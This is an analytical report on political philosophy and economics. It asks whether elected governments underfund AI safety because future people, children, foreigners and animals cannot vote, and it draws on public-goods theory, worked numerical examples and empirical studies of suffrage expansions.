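# Representing future generations and other non-voters in the governance of advanced AI

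## Who is affected by advanced AI but has no vote

Elected governments make decisions that affect many people who could not vote for them. Political theorists have discussed this problem mostly in connection with climate change, public debt and pensions, but advanced AI raises it too. The term "advanced AI" usually covers systems that can do much of the intellectual work humans do, and the more capable systems that companies expect to build next. Governments decide how much AI safety research to fund, which tests companies must run before releasing a system, how fast development may go, and which rules later governments will inherit. These decisions will affect children, foreigners and people born in the next century, none of whom can vote on them.

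A short argument leads from there to the claim that democracies will spend too little on making AI safe:

1. Safety for advanced AI is a public good.
2. Many of those who benefit from it cannot vote.
3. Elected governments answer to voters.
4. Elected governments therefore buy too little of it.

A public good is something that one person can enjoy without leaving less for others, and that is hard to withhold from people who do not pay. The usual example is a street lamp, which lights the pavement for everyone who walks by. AI safety means research, testing and safeguards meant to stop advanced AI from causing severe harm. Some of it is a private good, because a company can charge customers for a more reliable system. The first step of the argument concerns the rest, especially work that lowers the chance of a disaster reaching far beyond the company's customers. If a laboratory in California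 finds a way to keep a powerful system under human control, people in Peru are safer whether or not Peru paid for the research.

The worst such disaster would be an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of most of humanity's prospects. The familiar example is an asteroid strike like the one that wiped out the dinosaurs. *Longtermist Political Philosophy* (Barrett and Schmidt, 2022) lists artificial intelligence among the possible causes, along with nuclear war, pandemics and climate change.

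"Too little" in the fourth step means underprovision, which is supply below the level at which one more unit would cost as much as it is worth to everyone affected. Suppose one more street lamp costs £1,000. It is worth £600 to the residents who would pay for it and £700 to people from other streets who walk through at night. The residents will not buy the lamp, although its total value of £1,300 is more than its cost.

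### Why governments might neglect people without votes

Presentism is the tendency of political decisions to favour people alive now over those who will live later, as when a town borrows for sixty years to build a swimming pool that will last thirty. In *Representing Future Generations*, Thompson (2010) finds four sources of it in democracies. First, people prefer what is near to what is distant, and a responsive government acts on that preference. Second, democratic theory has long held that individuals are the best guardians of their own interests, which directs representatives to the opinions of existing citizens. Third, politicians hold office for a few years and want results within that time. Fourth, older voters are numerous enough to win policies that the young pay for but cannot expect to enjoy on the same terms.

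*Institutions for the Long Run*, an article in favour of political reform, argues that in a two-party election, under some simplifying assumptions, each party does best by catering to the median voter. This is the person in the middle of the range of voters' opinions, and people outside the electorate cannot shift that middle.

Thompson separates presentism from short-sightedness about one's own future. A voter who saves too little for old age is imprudent, and politicians can win that voter over by pointing to a later reward. That appeal doesn't work when one person makes the sacrifice and another benefits. Caney, in *Democratic Reform, Intergenerational Justice and the Challenges of the Long-Term*, uses "presentism" for both failings, which is a common usage. The difference matters for AI safety because if a government underfunds it when voters misjudge a danger to themselves, the cause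 is not that other people lack votes.

There is also a gap between the third step and the fourth. Voters care about their children and grandchildren, and many care about strangers. They also benefit from AI safety themselves, since a catastrophe that killed everyone would kill them too. If voters wanted enough safety for their own sake, non-voters would be protected too.

On some decisions about AI, the interests of current voters and future generations diverge. A 70-year-old voter with heart disease may want AI-assisted medicine soon, even at some added risk to everyone, while a person born in 2100 might gain from a slower and safer start. Writers on the long-term future use the term "lock-in" for rules or concentrations of power that later generations can hardly reverse. Such arrangements may suit only the generation that sets them up.

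### Future people, children, distant people and animals

This report uses "non-voters" to mean everyone who is affected by a government's decision but has no vote in choosing that government. They lack the vote for different reasons. In *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory*, Arrhenius distinguishes the question of how much knowledge and rationality a voter needs from the question of beings who cannot take part at all but could have proxies. Children are usually excluded on the first ground. The second question covers future people and, on views that count them, animals. Neither applies to foreigners, who are competent adults living outside the country's borders.

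Future people, meaning those who do not yet exist, could inherit cures and wealth from advanced AI. It could also prevent them from ever living, or leave them under rules they cannot change. Barrett and Schmidt describe two ways this last outcome could happen. A dictatorship could use AI surveillance to hold power for a very long time, or a very powerful AI system's initial goals could persist. If humans last as long as a typical mammalian species, about a million years, they have some 700,000 years left. The more cautious estimates that Barrett and Schmidt report put the expected number of future people at 10^14, or about 10,000 for each person alive today. Estimates that allow for space settlement or digital minds run from 10^18 to 10^45. These figures rest on guesses about how long humanity will last, but even the coming century would bring some 13 billion people at the present rate of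 about 130 million births a year.

Children already exist, and most have parents who vote with them in mind. They have more years ahead than adults to benefit from AI or be harmed by it, and they are at school preparing for jobs that AI may change or eliminate. Their exclusion from voting is temporary, so it matters most for decisions that nobody can reverse by the time they are old enough to vote.

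Distant people are those now living in other countries, who have no vote in the state that decides. Only a few states host the companies that build the most capable systems. An accident or an attack could cross any border, while better medicine and higher incomes may reach poorer countries late. Goodin, in *Proximity Principle, Adieu*, argues that companies and other private actors may cause most of these distant effects, but that states are often essential in making them possible. He also points out that foreigners who live permanently in a country typically cannot vote there. They do not fit neatly into any one group, though they share most of the risks faced by neighbours who can vote.

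AI could help animals by making meat substitutes cheap, or harm them by making intensive farming even cheaper. Barrett and Schmidt observe that animals, like future people, are extremely numerous and have no political influence. Some philosophers would also count AI systems among the non-voters affected if any turn out to have experiences, but whether any do or could is disputed.

These groups become harder to separate over time. Thompson writes that a democracy's citizens in the far future are as likely to descend from foreigners as from its present citizens, so a state could not help only its own posterity even if it wanted to.

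### The all-affected principle and its limits

The complaint that these groups have no say usually rests on the all-affected principle, which holds that those affected by a decision should have a part in making it. Fung and Gray, in *The All-Affected Principle*, trace it to a maxim in Justinian's law code that what touches all must be approved by all. They illustrate it with a novel in which a Texan billionaire fires sulphur into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet. The climate improves in some countries, but others get storms, and their people have no democratic means of influencing the project. AI resembles that case in one respect, since companies make many of the important decisions. Most of the theorists whom Fung and Gray introduce would apply the principle to companies as well as governments.

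Robert Dahl, the political scientist who did most to revive the principle that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it, considered it very likely the best general principle of inclusion that anyone would find. But he also saw that it had odd implications. He asked whether people who pay more tax should have more say because they are more affected, and whether a city's residents should vote only on the issues that affect them, such as schools but not zoning. A friend in Latin America had told him, half seriously, that Latin Americans should vote in United States elections, and Dahl could not quite dismiss the idea.

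The usual objection to the all-affected principle, which gives a say to everyone a decision affects, is that it sets no limit on the electorate. Goodin accepts this consequence. He argues that living close together was only ever a rough sign that people dealt with one another often, deeply and on many matters, and that global trade and power have made it a poor one. Fung and Gray summarise his earlier work as proposing that everyone in the world have a vote, through representatives, on every decision that might affect them. Valentini, in *Who Should Decide?*, thinks it is a mistake to search for a principle that settles who should have a say. Borrowing an example from Robert Nozick, she notes that rejected suitors are deeply affected by a person's choice of whom to marry but have no right to a say in it. The main rival, the all-subjected principle, would give a say to everyone a decision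 binds, and it too extends the electorate far beyond national borders.

Future people raise a different difficulty for the principle that everyone affected by a decision should take part in it. In *Future People, the All Affected Principle, and the Limits of the Aggregation*, Tännsjö sets out the argument that ordinary political decisions affect future people, who cannot be included, so the principle is wrong, or at least utopian. He rejects the premise that these decisions affect future people. Large policies change who meets whom and when they conceive children, so after some generations a different policy would have produced different people. Those who live under the chosen policy cannot say that it made them worse off, because without it they would not exist. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem.

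Tännsjö still believes that disposing of nuclear waste carelessly would be wrong, but for reasons that do not depend on any particular victim. His reasoning matters most for extinction, the largest loss in the argument about AI, because on his account people who never come to exist are not affected at all. A person-affecting view also excludes them, since it counts only what happens to people who exist or will exist whatever is decided. An impersonal view also counts the good lives that a decision would bring about or prevent, and on that view the loss is enormous. In the Blog of the APA's *Democracy and Future Generations*, the philosopher Iñigo González-Ricoy mentions that one way around the non-identity problem is to assign rights to future persons as a type, whoever they turn out to be. That helps with harms to people who will live, but it is harder to see how it could help if there are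 no future people.

The four-step argument can survive most of these objections because it does not require a world electorate. Fung and Gray describe a modest use of the principle as a tripwire. If a decision harms people's important interests and they have no influence over it, something may be wrong, and further inquiry must show what. The tripwire works for children and distant people without any puzzle about identity, but it works for future people only on some moral views.

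### A vote, a trustee or a counted interest

Suppose a town plans an airport next to a national border. It could let people across the border vote in its referendum. It could give them a trustee (a person or body appointed to act for the interests of those who cannot appoint it themselves) to argue for them at the planning hearing. Or it could guarantee only that officials count their interests, by ordering a noise study and giving their lost sleep the same weight as anyone else's.

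A vote lets people speak for themselves and remove a representative who ignores them. Older children and people who live far away could use a vote, but future people and animals could not. Lawrence and Reder (2025), in *The Democratic Ideal and Its Normative Value for Future Generations*, therefore use the all-affected principle as a basis for proxies who act for future generations.

Setälä (2024) argues in *The Politics of Non‐Existence* that the weakness of trustees is that future people can neither authorise them nor hold them to account. If a trustee claimed that future people would want AI development slowed or hastened, those people could not tell the trustee whether the claim was right. González-Ricoy reports in the Blog of the APA that Anja Karnein worries such trustees may use posterity as a convenient cover for their own agenda. Tännsjö calls reserved legislative seats for posterity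 a non-starter because of the same lack of accountability. In Thompson's more modest view of what acting for the future requires, present citizens should protect the democratic process so that later citizens can decide for themselves what they need. For AI, this suggests that the first priority is to avoid lock-in.

Decision-makers can consider the interests of non-voters without anyone representing them. Valentini separates the question of who should decide from the question of how the decider should reason, and she finds the all-affected principle more plausible as an answer to the second, though with exceptions there too. *Future Generations in Democracy* warns that genuine representation of future people has democratic drawbacks, including a breach of political equality between living citizens, while impartial deliberation could give future interests their due. Setälä's work suggests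 a reason to doubt that deliberation is enough. She distinguishes misrepresentation, which is getting future interests wrong, from negligence, which is failing to give them proper consideration because nobody raises them, policymakers do not inform themselves about them, or policymakers know them and ignore them. Better deliberation can correct misrepresentation, but it may do less about negligence when interest groups or a majority of voters oppose those interests.

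### Questions for an assessment

Whoever wants to judge the four-step argument has to settle several questions, and the order matters because later answers depend on earlier ones.

1. Which non-voters count, and does the loss of people who would never exist count too?
2. Under what conditions do elections leave a public good undersupplied when some of those who benefit have no vote?
3. Do democracies in fact neglect people who cannot vote?
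4. How much AI safety would present voters pay for if they considered only themselves, and how much do future people add?
5. How does actual spending compare with that amount, and what besides missing votes could explain a shortfall?
6. On which decisions, such as the pace of development, do the interests of present and future people part ways?
7. Do animals and distant people fare as the argument would predict?
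8. Which remedy fits the cause: votes, trustees, a duty to count interests, or better information for the voters who already exist?

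## Why a good that benefits non-voters may be undersupplied

### Samuelson's condition

In 1954 the economist Paul Samuelson published the standard rule for how much of a public good to buy. Under this rule, called Samuelson's condition, a community should keep buying until the total value that everyone affected puts on one more unit has fallen to the cost of that unit. The town should therefore buy the street lamp described earlier, which costs £1,000 and is worth £1,300 in total.

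For private goods, as Bergstrom (2002) explains in *Allocation and Distribution*, economists add up the quantities that people want at a given price. If one customer wants two loaves and another wants three, the baker needs five. Everyone gets the same quantity of a public good, so economists instead add up the values that different people put on the same unit. *Pure and Impure Public Goods* treats bread as a special case of this rule, in which nobody else values your loaf, so your own valuation has to cover its cost. A government that counts only voters treats a public good as if it were the voters' bread, because it sets non-voters' valuations at zero when they are not zero.

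Bergstrom gives an example with two people and three units of resources, which they can keep for private use or turn into a public good. Each person's wellbeing is the amount they keep plus the square root of the amount of the public good. Their combined wellbeing is highest with one unit of the public good. If one of them controls all the resources and is selfish, that person supplies only a quarter of a unit. The other person still benefits from that quarter unit. In the same way, non-voters get some protection from a government that ignores them, but less than they would get if it considered their interests.

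Samuelson's condition defines the right amount of a public good but doesn't provide a way to find it. Hammond's *The Economist as Social Physician* describes Samuelson's worry that people will hide how much they value a public good in the hope that others will pay for it. Future people cannot report a valuation at all, so someone else has to guess it. Valuations in money also depend on income. A farmer in Malawi may be able to pay very little for AI safety, but that doesn't mean he cares less about staying alive than a dentist in Boston does. Whoever adds up the benefits to distant people has to decide whether to correct for differences in income.

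### A worked example

Suppose the benefits of AI safety rise with the natural logarithm of spending. Each doubling of spending then adds the same benefit, so the tenth unit does more good than the hundredth. Suppose also that the weight on these benefits is 60 for voters, 50 for distant people and 100 for future people. If S is the amount spent, the benefit to voters is 60 × ln(S), so one more unit of spending is worth 60/S to them and costs 1. Voters who pay the whole bill and consider only themselves therefore spend 60 units, the point where 60/S = 1.

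One more unit is worth 210/S to everyone combined, so the best level is 210. If voters give everyone else's benefits a weight of 0.2, they act as if the total were 60 + 0.2 × 150 = 90.

| Whose benefits count | Level chosen | Value to everyone of one more unit |
|---|---|---|
| Voters only | 60 | 3.50 |
| Voters in full, others at 0.2 | 90 | 2.33 |
| Everyone in full | 210 | 1.00 |

The weights are illustrative. In this example, caring about others at a fifth of full weight closes only a fifth of the gap in spending but recovers almost half of the lost net benefit, because the first units of added spending bring the most benefit. Net benefit (total benefit minus cost) is 113 higher when spending is 210 than when it is 60, and raising spending from 60 to 90 achieves 55 of that gain.

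The size of the gap also depends on how quickly benefits diminish as more of the good is supplied. If benefits grow with the logarithm of the amount supplied, voters supply the same share of the ideal amount as their share of the weights, here 29%. If benefits grow with the square root, as in Bergstrom's example, voters supply the square of that share, or about 8%. There is no gap if voters would fund all the useful work for their own benefit. Suppose there are only enough competent researchers to use 50 units of spending, and voters would want 60 for their own benefit. Voters then pay for all 50, and non-voters lose nothing by having no vote.

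### Causes that would remain if everyone could vote

Jones, O'Brien and Ryan (2024), in *Representation of Future Generations in United Kingdom Policy-Making*, give two reasons why governments do too little about catastrophic risks. A country that reduces these risks bears much of the cost while the benefits spread around the world, and many of the people who benefit do not exist yet. The mismatch between national costs and global benefits would remain even if every person, born or unborn, had a vote in their own country.

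Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues argue in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* that states, companies and research institutions may all underinvest in safety because they can benefit from what others spend, which economists call free-riding. Suppose there are two countries, and the residents of each have a combined weight of 60. Each country wants total spending to reach 60, so if one pays for all of it, the other pays nothing. The best total for the two together is 120, which they could reach by signing a treaty to spend 60 each, without giving anyone a new vote.

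In that example, 60 units are missing because each country ignores how its spending benefits the other's residents. This is the same shortfall that appeared earlier when a government gave distant people no weight. Treating free-riding between states and foreigners' lack of a vote as separate causes, and adding their effects, would therefore count the same shortfall twice.

Blomquist and colleagues also note an exception, which is that a state may have so much at stake that it will provide a public good whatever others do. If one country has a weight of 60 and another has 20, the first will buy 60 units on its own. This makes both safer, though the best total for the two is 80 units.

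Competition can do more damage than free-riding. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models a race between two developers of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do all the intellectual work humans do). Suppose that releasing it first is worth 10 to the winner, and that either developer's system brings a risk of disaster with an expected cost of 30 to each of them. A developer whose rival will release anyway ends up with −30 by waiting and −20 by releasing first. Releasing first would still be better by 10 if the expected cost were 3,000, because the developer bears that cost either way. Yet both developers would prefer that neither release.

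This result depends on strong assumptions: the winner takes nearly everything, the rival will not stop, and the danger is the same whoever goes first. Tan acknowledges an earlier model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which mutual restraint can hold if the two sides choose it before the race begins. But where Tan's assumptions hold, extending the vote would not help, because the disaster would already harm the existing voters on both sides. Tan proposes making developers liable for harm and having the winner share the prize.

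Even voters may not get the safety they would want. A voter who spends twenty hours reading about tests for AI systems has almost no chance of changing the result of an election, so most people sensibly do something else with the time. Economists call this rational ignorance, and it would affect new voters as much as existing ones.

Prevention is also hard to see, because a disaster that a safety test stops never happens. *Austerity Reduces Public Health Investment* describes preventive health care as a "quiet" policy: its costs are immediate, its benefits are diffuse and delayed, and parties cannot win votes with it. Good Authority, a political science site, adds that a later politician may get the credit for today's preparations. Healy and Malhotra found that American voters reward disaster relief but not preparedness, although Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter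 Their Political Party* (2026) reports majority support for spending on prevention.

Better-informed voters might not solve this. In *Preventing Prevention*, Gailmard and Patty (2019) build a model in which voters do not know politicians' motives. When a minister signs a large contract for a flood wall, for example, voters cannot easily tell whether she wants the wall or wants to please the builder. Fully rational voters in the model are certain that incumbents spend less on prevention than would be good for voters, yet they re-elect those incumbents at very high rates.

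The effects of these causes and of missing votes multiply, so it is hard to say how much of a shortfall each one explains. In the earlier example, the weights were 60 for voters and 210 for everyone. If prevention is so hard to see that politicians respond to only a third of its benefits, the government spends 20 instead of 210, a shortfall of 190. Counting everyone would raise spending by 50, to 70, if prevention stayed hard to see. If voters first learned to see prevention clearly, spending would rise to 60, and counting everyone would then add 150. Missing votes therefore account for either 50 or 150 of the shortfall, depending on which problem is solved first.

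### What narrows the gap

The most obvious remedy is that voters care about their own families, which should lead them to give future people some weight. It is less clear that they care about people born in 2200, whom they will never meet.

Generations also overlap. An 18-year-old voter today may well be alive in 2090, after sharing a country with people who will live well into the next century. If every generation looks after the next one, even distant generations can be protected. This works less well against a harm that appears only after several generations, such as a constitutional rule written for AI systems that suits everyone for a hundred years and then cannot be changed.

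Prices give even a selfish person some reason to care about the distant future. A homeowner who votes for a sea wall may be dead before the sea rises, but the house will sell for more now if buyers expect it to stay dry. The same is true of farmland and of shares in companies expected to last. This incentive is weaker for more distant benefits. At an interest rate of 3%, a benefit of £1,000 a century from now adds only about £52 to today's price. The incentive is also limited to benefits that an owner can sell, so if AI safety allows a billion more people to live good lives, no house price will include what those lives are worth to the people who live them.

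### Letting later people pay

Public debt is a more direct way to include future people in the bargain. In the worked example, voters and future people together have a weight of 160, so the best level of spending for the two groups is 160. Raising spending from 60 to 160 would give voters 59 in benefits and future people 98, but voters would pay the full 100, so they would refuse. If debt could move half of the extra cost to future people, each group would pay 50, which is less than its benefit. Distant people would also gain, and would pay nothing.

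The economist Duncan Foley and the philosopher John Broome have proposed something like this for climate change, which Broome calls "efficiency without sacrifice". Rendall (2021), in *Public debt and intergenerational ethics*, explains how it could work even though resources can't be sent back from the future. The government borrows money and spends it on prevention. Interest rates rise, so businesses borrow less and build fewer offices and factories. People today consume as much as before, and later people inherit fewer buildings but a safer world.

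Borrowing may be unfair to later people, who never agreed to the loan. The Prindle Institute (2022) describes the common complaint that those alive today enjoy the benefits and leave the bill to others, so governments are tempted to borrow too much. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner calls debt-financed climate policy a kind of intergenerational extortion, since the present generation is in effect charging its descendants for not harming them. Rendall replies that whether a debt wrongs later people depends on everything else they inherit. Countries have long borrowed to fight justified wars, and few people think the generation alive at the time should have borne the whole cost. Later people are also likely to be richer than we are, provided that no catastrophe happens, and this argument is stronger if AI itself makes them rich.

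The fairness argument for debt-financed prevention is strongest for extinction. If a country borrows for a flood wall and the wall fails, the survivors have to repay the loan and repair their houses too. If efforts to prevent extinction fail, no taxpayers are left to repay the debt and no lenders are left to go unpaid. If extinction doesn't happen, taxpayers might still have to repay a loan for research that turned out to be useless, or for protection against a danger that was never real. But people routinely buy fire insurance on those terms, and Rendall, in *Climate change and the threat of disaster*, describes debt-financed prevention as insurance taken out at our grandchildren's expense. The argument does not carry over to a disaster that people survive. Citizens of a permanent AI-run dictatorship, for example, would still owe the money their ancestors borrowed to prevent it.

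Borrowing for prevention also has practical limits. Rendall reports an objection from Aaron Maltais and Rob Lawlor that much investment serves people already alive, so voters still make a sacrifice if the borrowing leaves less money for schools or medical research. One country can avoid part of this sacrifice by borrowing abroad, and Rendall suggests that a single state or a small group could finance a clean-energy programme that way, but the world as a whole cannot. Governments could also use the borrowed money to cut taxes before an election instead of spending it on prevention.

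Lenders may also want more interest if they think the world could end, because they may not live to spend the repayment and so have a reason to spend the money now.

### The paradox of doom

Growiec and Prettner (2025) argue in *The Paradox of Doom* that people spend less on preventing extinction as they come to think it more likely. They think that taking the risk seriously makes people less patient, and that impatient people invest less in preventing disasters.

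Growiec and Prettner model two risks. In each period, humanity dies out with probability M. If it survives, each person dies of ordinary causes with probability m. These risks are the only reasons in the model for preferring benefits sooner.

A selfish person values a benefit in the next period at (1 − m) × (1 − M) times the value of the same benefit now, because that is their chance of being alive to enjoy it. It makes no difference to such a person whether only they die or everyone does.

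If people care about their descendants as much as about themselves, ordinary deaths no longer reduce the value of future benefits in a population of constant size. Births replace those who die, so there will always be someone in the family to enjoy the benefits unless humanity dies out. The value of a benefit t periods ahead is then (1 − M) to the power t.

If people believe that the annual risk of extinction is 0.1%, a project that costs 100 now and brings benefits of 150 in fifty years goes ahead, because those benefits are worth 143 today. If they come to believe that the risk is 1%, the benefits are worth 91 and they drop the project. Growiec and Prettner extend this to projects that would reduce the risk of extinction. Impatience makes those projects less attractive, so the risk grows, which makes people more impatient.

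This discount does not arise because future people lack votes. Growiec and Prettner find the same discount for a family of constant size and, in the long run, for a benevolent planner who counts every generation. A trustee for future people would also have to discount their benefits, because those people might never exist.

The argument is weakest where it infers that impatience leads to less prevention. Growiec and Prettner model how people value future consumption, but they discuss spending on prevention only afterwards, without modeling it. Unlike the fifty-year project, prevention changes M itself, and when the danger is larger, there is more of it for prevention to remove.

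A calculation with their own discount factor shows when the paradox holds. Suppose each year of humanity's survival is worth 1. If the risk is a constant M a year, the expected value of the future is 1/M, which is 1,000 at a risk of 0.1% and 100 at a risk of 1%. The gain from prevention then depends on how long the danger lasts.

| Believed annual risk without prevention | Gain from removing all risk for ten years | Gain from cutting the risk by a tenth for ever |
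|---|---|---|
| 0.1% for ever | 10 | 111 |
| 1% for ever | 10 | 11 |
| 1% for ten years, then 0.1% | 96 | 111 |

The first two rows support Growiec and Prettner. If the danger never ends, a tenfold higher risk adds nothing to the gain from ten safe years, because people who survive the decade are more likely to die out later. Permanently cutting the risk by a tenth becomes much less valuable. Harris's *Summary* (2023) covers a related argument from the philosopher David Thorstad's paper *High risk, low reward*. In the third row, the danger is high for only ten years, and removing it is worth 96, almost ten times as much as when the risk is low throughout. The paradox therefore depends heavily on assuming a constant risk, which someone who expects AI to be most dangerous during a short transition has good reason to reject.

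The model also requires people to be unsure when extinction will come, since Growiec and Prettner show that a known date would not make them any more impatient in the years before it. Its results also depend on the risk that people believe in, whatever the true risk is. Growiec and Prettner think that governments now act as if the risk were close to zero.

Other factors favour more prevention. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) points out that people become willing to pay more for safety as they grow richer. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Charles Jones, 2025) finds that in most of its scenarios the risk to people already alive justifies spending at least 1% of GDP a year.

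Growiec and Prettner allow one exception. If people believe that a specific measure, such as a pause in dangerous AI development or a certain line of safety research, will work, they can approve it and lower their estimate of the risk at the same time, which also makes them less impatient. If that is right, warnings about AI could backfire with voters who come to believe in the danger but doubt that anyone can reduce it.

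## Whether democracies neglect people who cannot vote

Researchers cannot directly test whether elected governments neglect future people by giving those people a vote, so they have studied how living voters treat benefits that come later and what governments did when more people gained the vote.

### Voters who reward relief but not preparation

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared federal disaster spending with presidential election results in about 3,100 US counties from 1988 to 2004. They separated relief, such as payments to farmers who lost their crops, from preparedness, such as flood control and earthquake planning. They looked at changes within each county, comparing a Florida county with its own past rather than with an Ohio county that never has hurricanes.

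When the government raised relief spending in a county from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points there. Nationally, this came to one extra vote for about every $27,000 in relief. Healy and Malhotra detected no gain in votes from preparedness spending. Their estimate of its effect was slightly below zero, and the margin of error rules out a gain close to the one from relief.

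Federal spending also favored relief over preparedness. Between 1985 and 2004, disasters caused an average of $16.5 billion in damage a year, and the government spent $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

Yet preparedness spending saved far more than it cost. Healy and Malhotra estimated that spending 1% more on it over two election cycles reduced damage in the next cycle by about 0.1%. The country was losing so much more to disasters than it spent preparing for them that this small reduction saved $49.4 million, while the extra spending cost $6.7 million. Each extra dollar therefore saved $7.37 within one election cycle. Levees keep working after the next election, so the researchers also counted later savings, assuming a 4% interest rate and 6% wear a year. This brought the total to about $15 for each dollar.

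The $15 figure is uncertain. The published standard error implies a 95% range of roughly $3 to $27, even if the assumptions about interest and wear are right. The figure is also an average, and if governments build the most urgent flood walls first, as Healy and Malhotra acknowledge, the next one will save less than that average. A county that receives federal money for flood control may also tighten its building rules at the same time, which would make the money look more effective than it was.

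Healy and Malhotra also tried to find out why voters ignore preparedness. Projects that began and ended within one presidential term won no more votes than the rest, so the reason is probably not that voters credit the wrong president for slow projects. Spending in the year before an election had about the same effect as spending over three years, so it is probably not that voters remember only the last few months either. Bigger projects won no more votes than small ones.

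Voters rewarded disaster relief that went to individuals, but not relief that paid for shared work such as clearing debris. Only 0.4% of preparedness spending went to individuals, too little to tell whether voters would reward a grant for strengthening their own roofs.

Most of the benefits that voters ignored in Healy and Malhotra's study would have gone to the voters themselves, although people often cite it as evidence that democracies neglect the future. On the study's assumptions, about 86% of the $15 benefit arrives within twenty years, so an American who was 40 in 1988 could expect to enjoy most of it. The study is good evidence that a democracy can spend too little on prevention, but not that this happens because some of the people who would benefit cannot vote.

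Voters do sometimes pay for prevention. In 2006, the year after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans, 64% of California voters approved $4.1 billion in borrowing for flood control. Support reached 67% in Los Angeles County, which most of the spending would not directly affect. Experts had been warning about California's levees since before the hurricane.

Public interest in prevention fades, though. In late 2006, 30% of New Orleans residents put repairs to levees, pumps and floodwalls among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% of voters there called hurricane protection the top concern, although the two questions were not quite the same. This may also explain how Georgia Tech's 2026 survey could find majority support for spending on prevention, since a person can favour a flood wall when a pollster asks about it and then vote on the price of petrol.

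### Impatience or doubt

People might undervalue later benefits because they are impatient or because they doubt that the benefits will ever come. Jacobs and Matthews (2012), in *Why do citizens discount the future?*, used a survey experiment to find out which.

In one experiment, researchers described a reform that would impose costs now to prevent a crisis in a government programme. The crisis was five years away for some participants and forty years away for others. According to the summary on Good Authority, support was nearly 20% higher when the benefits were five years away.

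Jacobs and Matthews attributed the difference mostly to people's doubts that the policy would work as promised over so long a period, or that later politicians would stick to it. They found little evidence that impatience explained the difference, or that people wanted benefits early because they expected to be richer later.

Such doubt can be reasonable. Suppose a voter thinks that each new government is 90% likely to keep a promise made by an earlier one. A benefit that has to survive one election then has a 90% chance of arriving. If it has to survive ten elections, or about forty years, the chance is 35%. This voter could care as much about 2066 as about next year and still prefer the quicker reform.

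The experiment has limits. Respondents gave up nothing by saying yes. Changing the delay from five years to forty also changes who benefits, since a 60-year-old considering a benefit forty years away is thinking mostly about other people. Doubt is also hard to separate from impatience. *Measuring Time Preferences in Large Surveys* warns that the usual survey questions mix up attitudes to time with attitudes to risk. Evidence on the role of trust is mixed as well. In another survey experiment, people only slightly preferred earlier results, and those who trusted politicians reacted to delay much as everyone else did.

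If doubt is the main problem, a representative for future people would not solve it, because voters would still doubt the promise. A government might do better to choose measures with early, visible results, such as a safety test that catches a dangerous AI system before its release. It could also pass a law that its successors would find hard to repeal, which might reassure voters but would risk lock-in.

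### What happened when more people could vote

Before the 19th Amendment extended the vote to women nationwide in 1920, American states could decide whether women voted, and 29 of the 48 had given them at least a partial right to vote. Miller (2008), in *Women's Suffrage, Political Responsiveness, and Child Survival in American History*, used the different dates to study what changed when women gained the vote.

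Legislators began to vote differently almost at once, and local spending on public health rose by 36%, according to a review by Kose, Kuka and Shenhav (2018). Much of the money paid for door-to-door campaigns that taught families about hygiene, when bacteriology was still a young science. Miller estimates that child mortality fell by 8–15%, or about 20,000 fewer deaths a year nationwide.

The fall in child deaths came entirely from infectious diseases that better hygiene could prevent, which makes some other explanations less likely. If the states that adopted suffrage had simply been getting richer, for example, deaths from other causes would probably have fallen too.

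A more serious worry is that women's organisations campaigned for both suffrage and child health, so child health might have improved anyway in states where they were strong. Miller (2006) checked for this in an early draft, *Women's Preferences and Child Survival in American History*. Child mortality showed no unusual change just before women gained the vote. The effect was also similar whether a state chose women's suffrage or had it only because the amendment required it. Still, the result may be partly specific to the United States. Studies of European countries that extended the vote usually find much smaller effects on spending, or none.

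Miller's study is closely relevant to non-voters because the children whose lives the campaigns saved could not vote before or after women's suffrage, but adults who cared about them gained the vote. Politicians responded before seeing how women would use it. In 1921 Congress passed the Sheppard-Towner Act, which gave the federal Children's Bureau more than a million dollars a year for five years. Miller's draft quotes a historian who thought Congress acted mainly because it feared women would punish it at the polls.

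A study of Brazil reaches a similar result in a different way. Until the mid-1990s Brazilians voted on paper and had to write down a candidate's name or number. In the state of São Paulo they had to pick one of 1,265 candidates for the state legislature alone. Almost a quarter of Brazilian adults could not read or write a simple note, and many ballots were blank or spoiled. The electoral authority then introduced a voting machine, mainly to count votes faster and more cheaply. The machine had a keypad like a telephone's, displayed the candidate's photograph, and warned voters who typed a number that matched no candidate.

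Brazil did not have enough voting machines for everyone in 1998, so only municipalities with more than 40,500 registered voters used them. *Voting Technology, Political Responsiveness, and Infant Health* (Fujiwara 2015) compares municipalities just above that cutoff with those just below it. In state legislature elections, the machines turned wasted ballots into valid votes equal to more than 10% of turnout. The gain was 15–18 percentage points in the half of municipalities with the most illiteracy and 9–11 points in the other half. In effect, the machines enfranchised millions of poorly educated Brazilians who already had the legal right to vote.

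Comparing municipalities could not show how this affected health care, because the new legislators governed whole states. Fujiwara therefore used differences in when states got most of their machines. In a hypothetical example, 70% of voters in Northland live in large municipalities, compared with 30% in Southland. Northland gets most of its machines in 1998, and Southland gets most of its machines in 2002, when the whole country used them. If the machines increase health spending, it should grow faster in Northland after 1998 and faster in Southland after 2002.

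Fujiwara found this reversal. He estimates that the machines raised health care's share of state budgets by 3.4 percentage points, increasing health spending by 34% over eight years. Among mothers who had not finished primary school, the share who made at least seven prenatal visits rose by 7 percentage points, and the share of babies with low birth weight fell by 0.5 points, from an average of 7.7%. More educated mothers, who were more likely to use private doctors, saw no such change.

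Brazil has only 27 states, so the evidence on health rests on far fewer cases than the evidence on voting. More honest counting may also explain some of the results. *Free or fair elections?* points out that the machines made it harder to add false votes to the tally sheets after the polls had closed. When politicians can no longer rely on fraud, they have to win more real votes, even if the same people vote. Fujiwara considers this explanation but finds little evidence that fraud accounts for his results.

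### Why these results do not carry over to future people

The American and Brazilian studies support the claim that elected governments answer to voters, and suggest that people without an effective vote can lose a great deal. There are several reasons to be cautious about concluding from them that people born in 2150 are losing even more.

Extending the vote changes policy in two main ways. Politicians may adopt new policies to win over the new voters, or the new voters may elect different politicians. Fujiwara does not try to measure how much each contributed in Brazil. Both depend on people being able to vote, and those born in 2150 cannot vote today.

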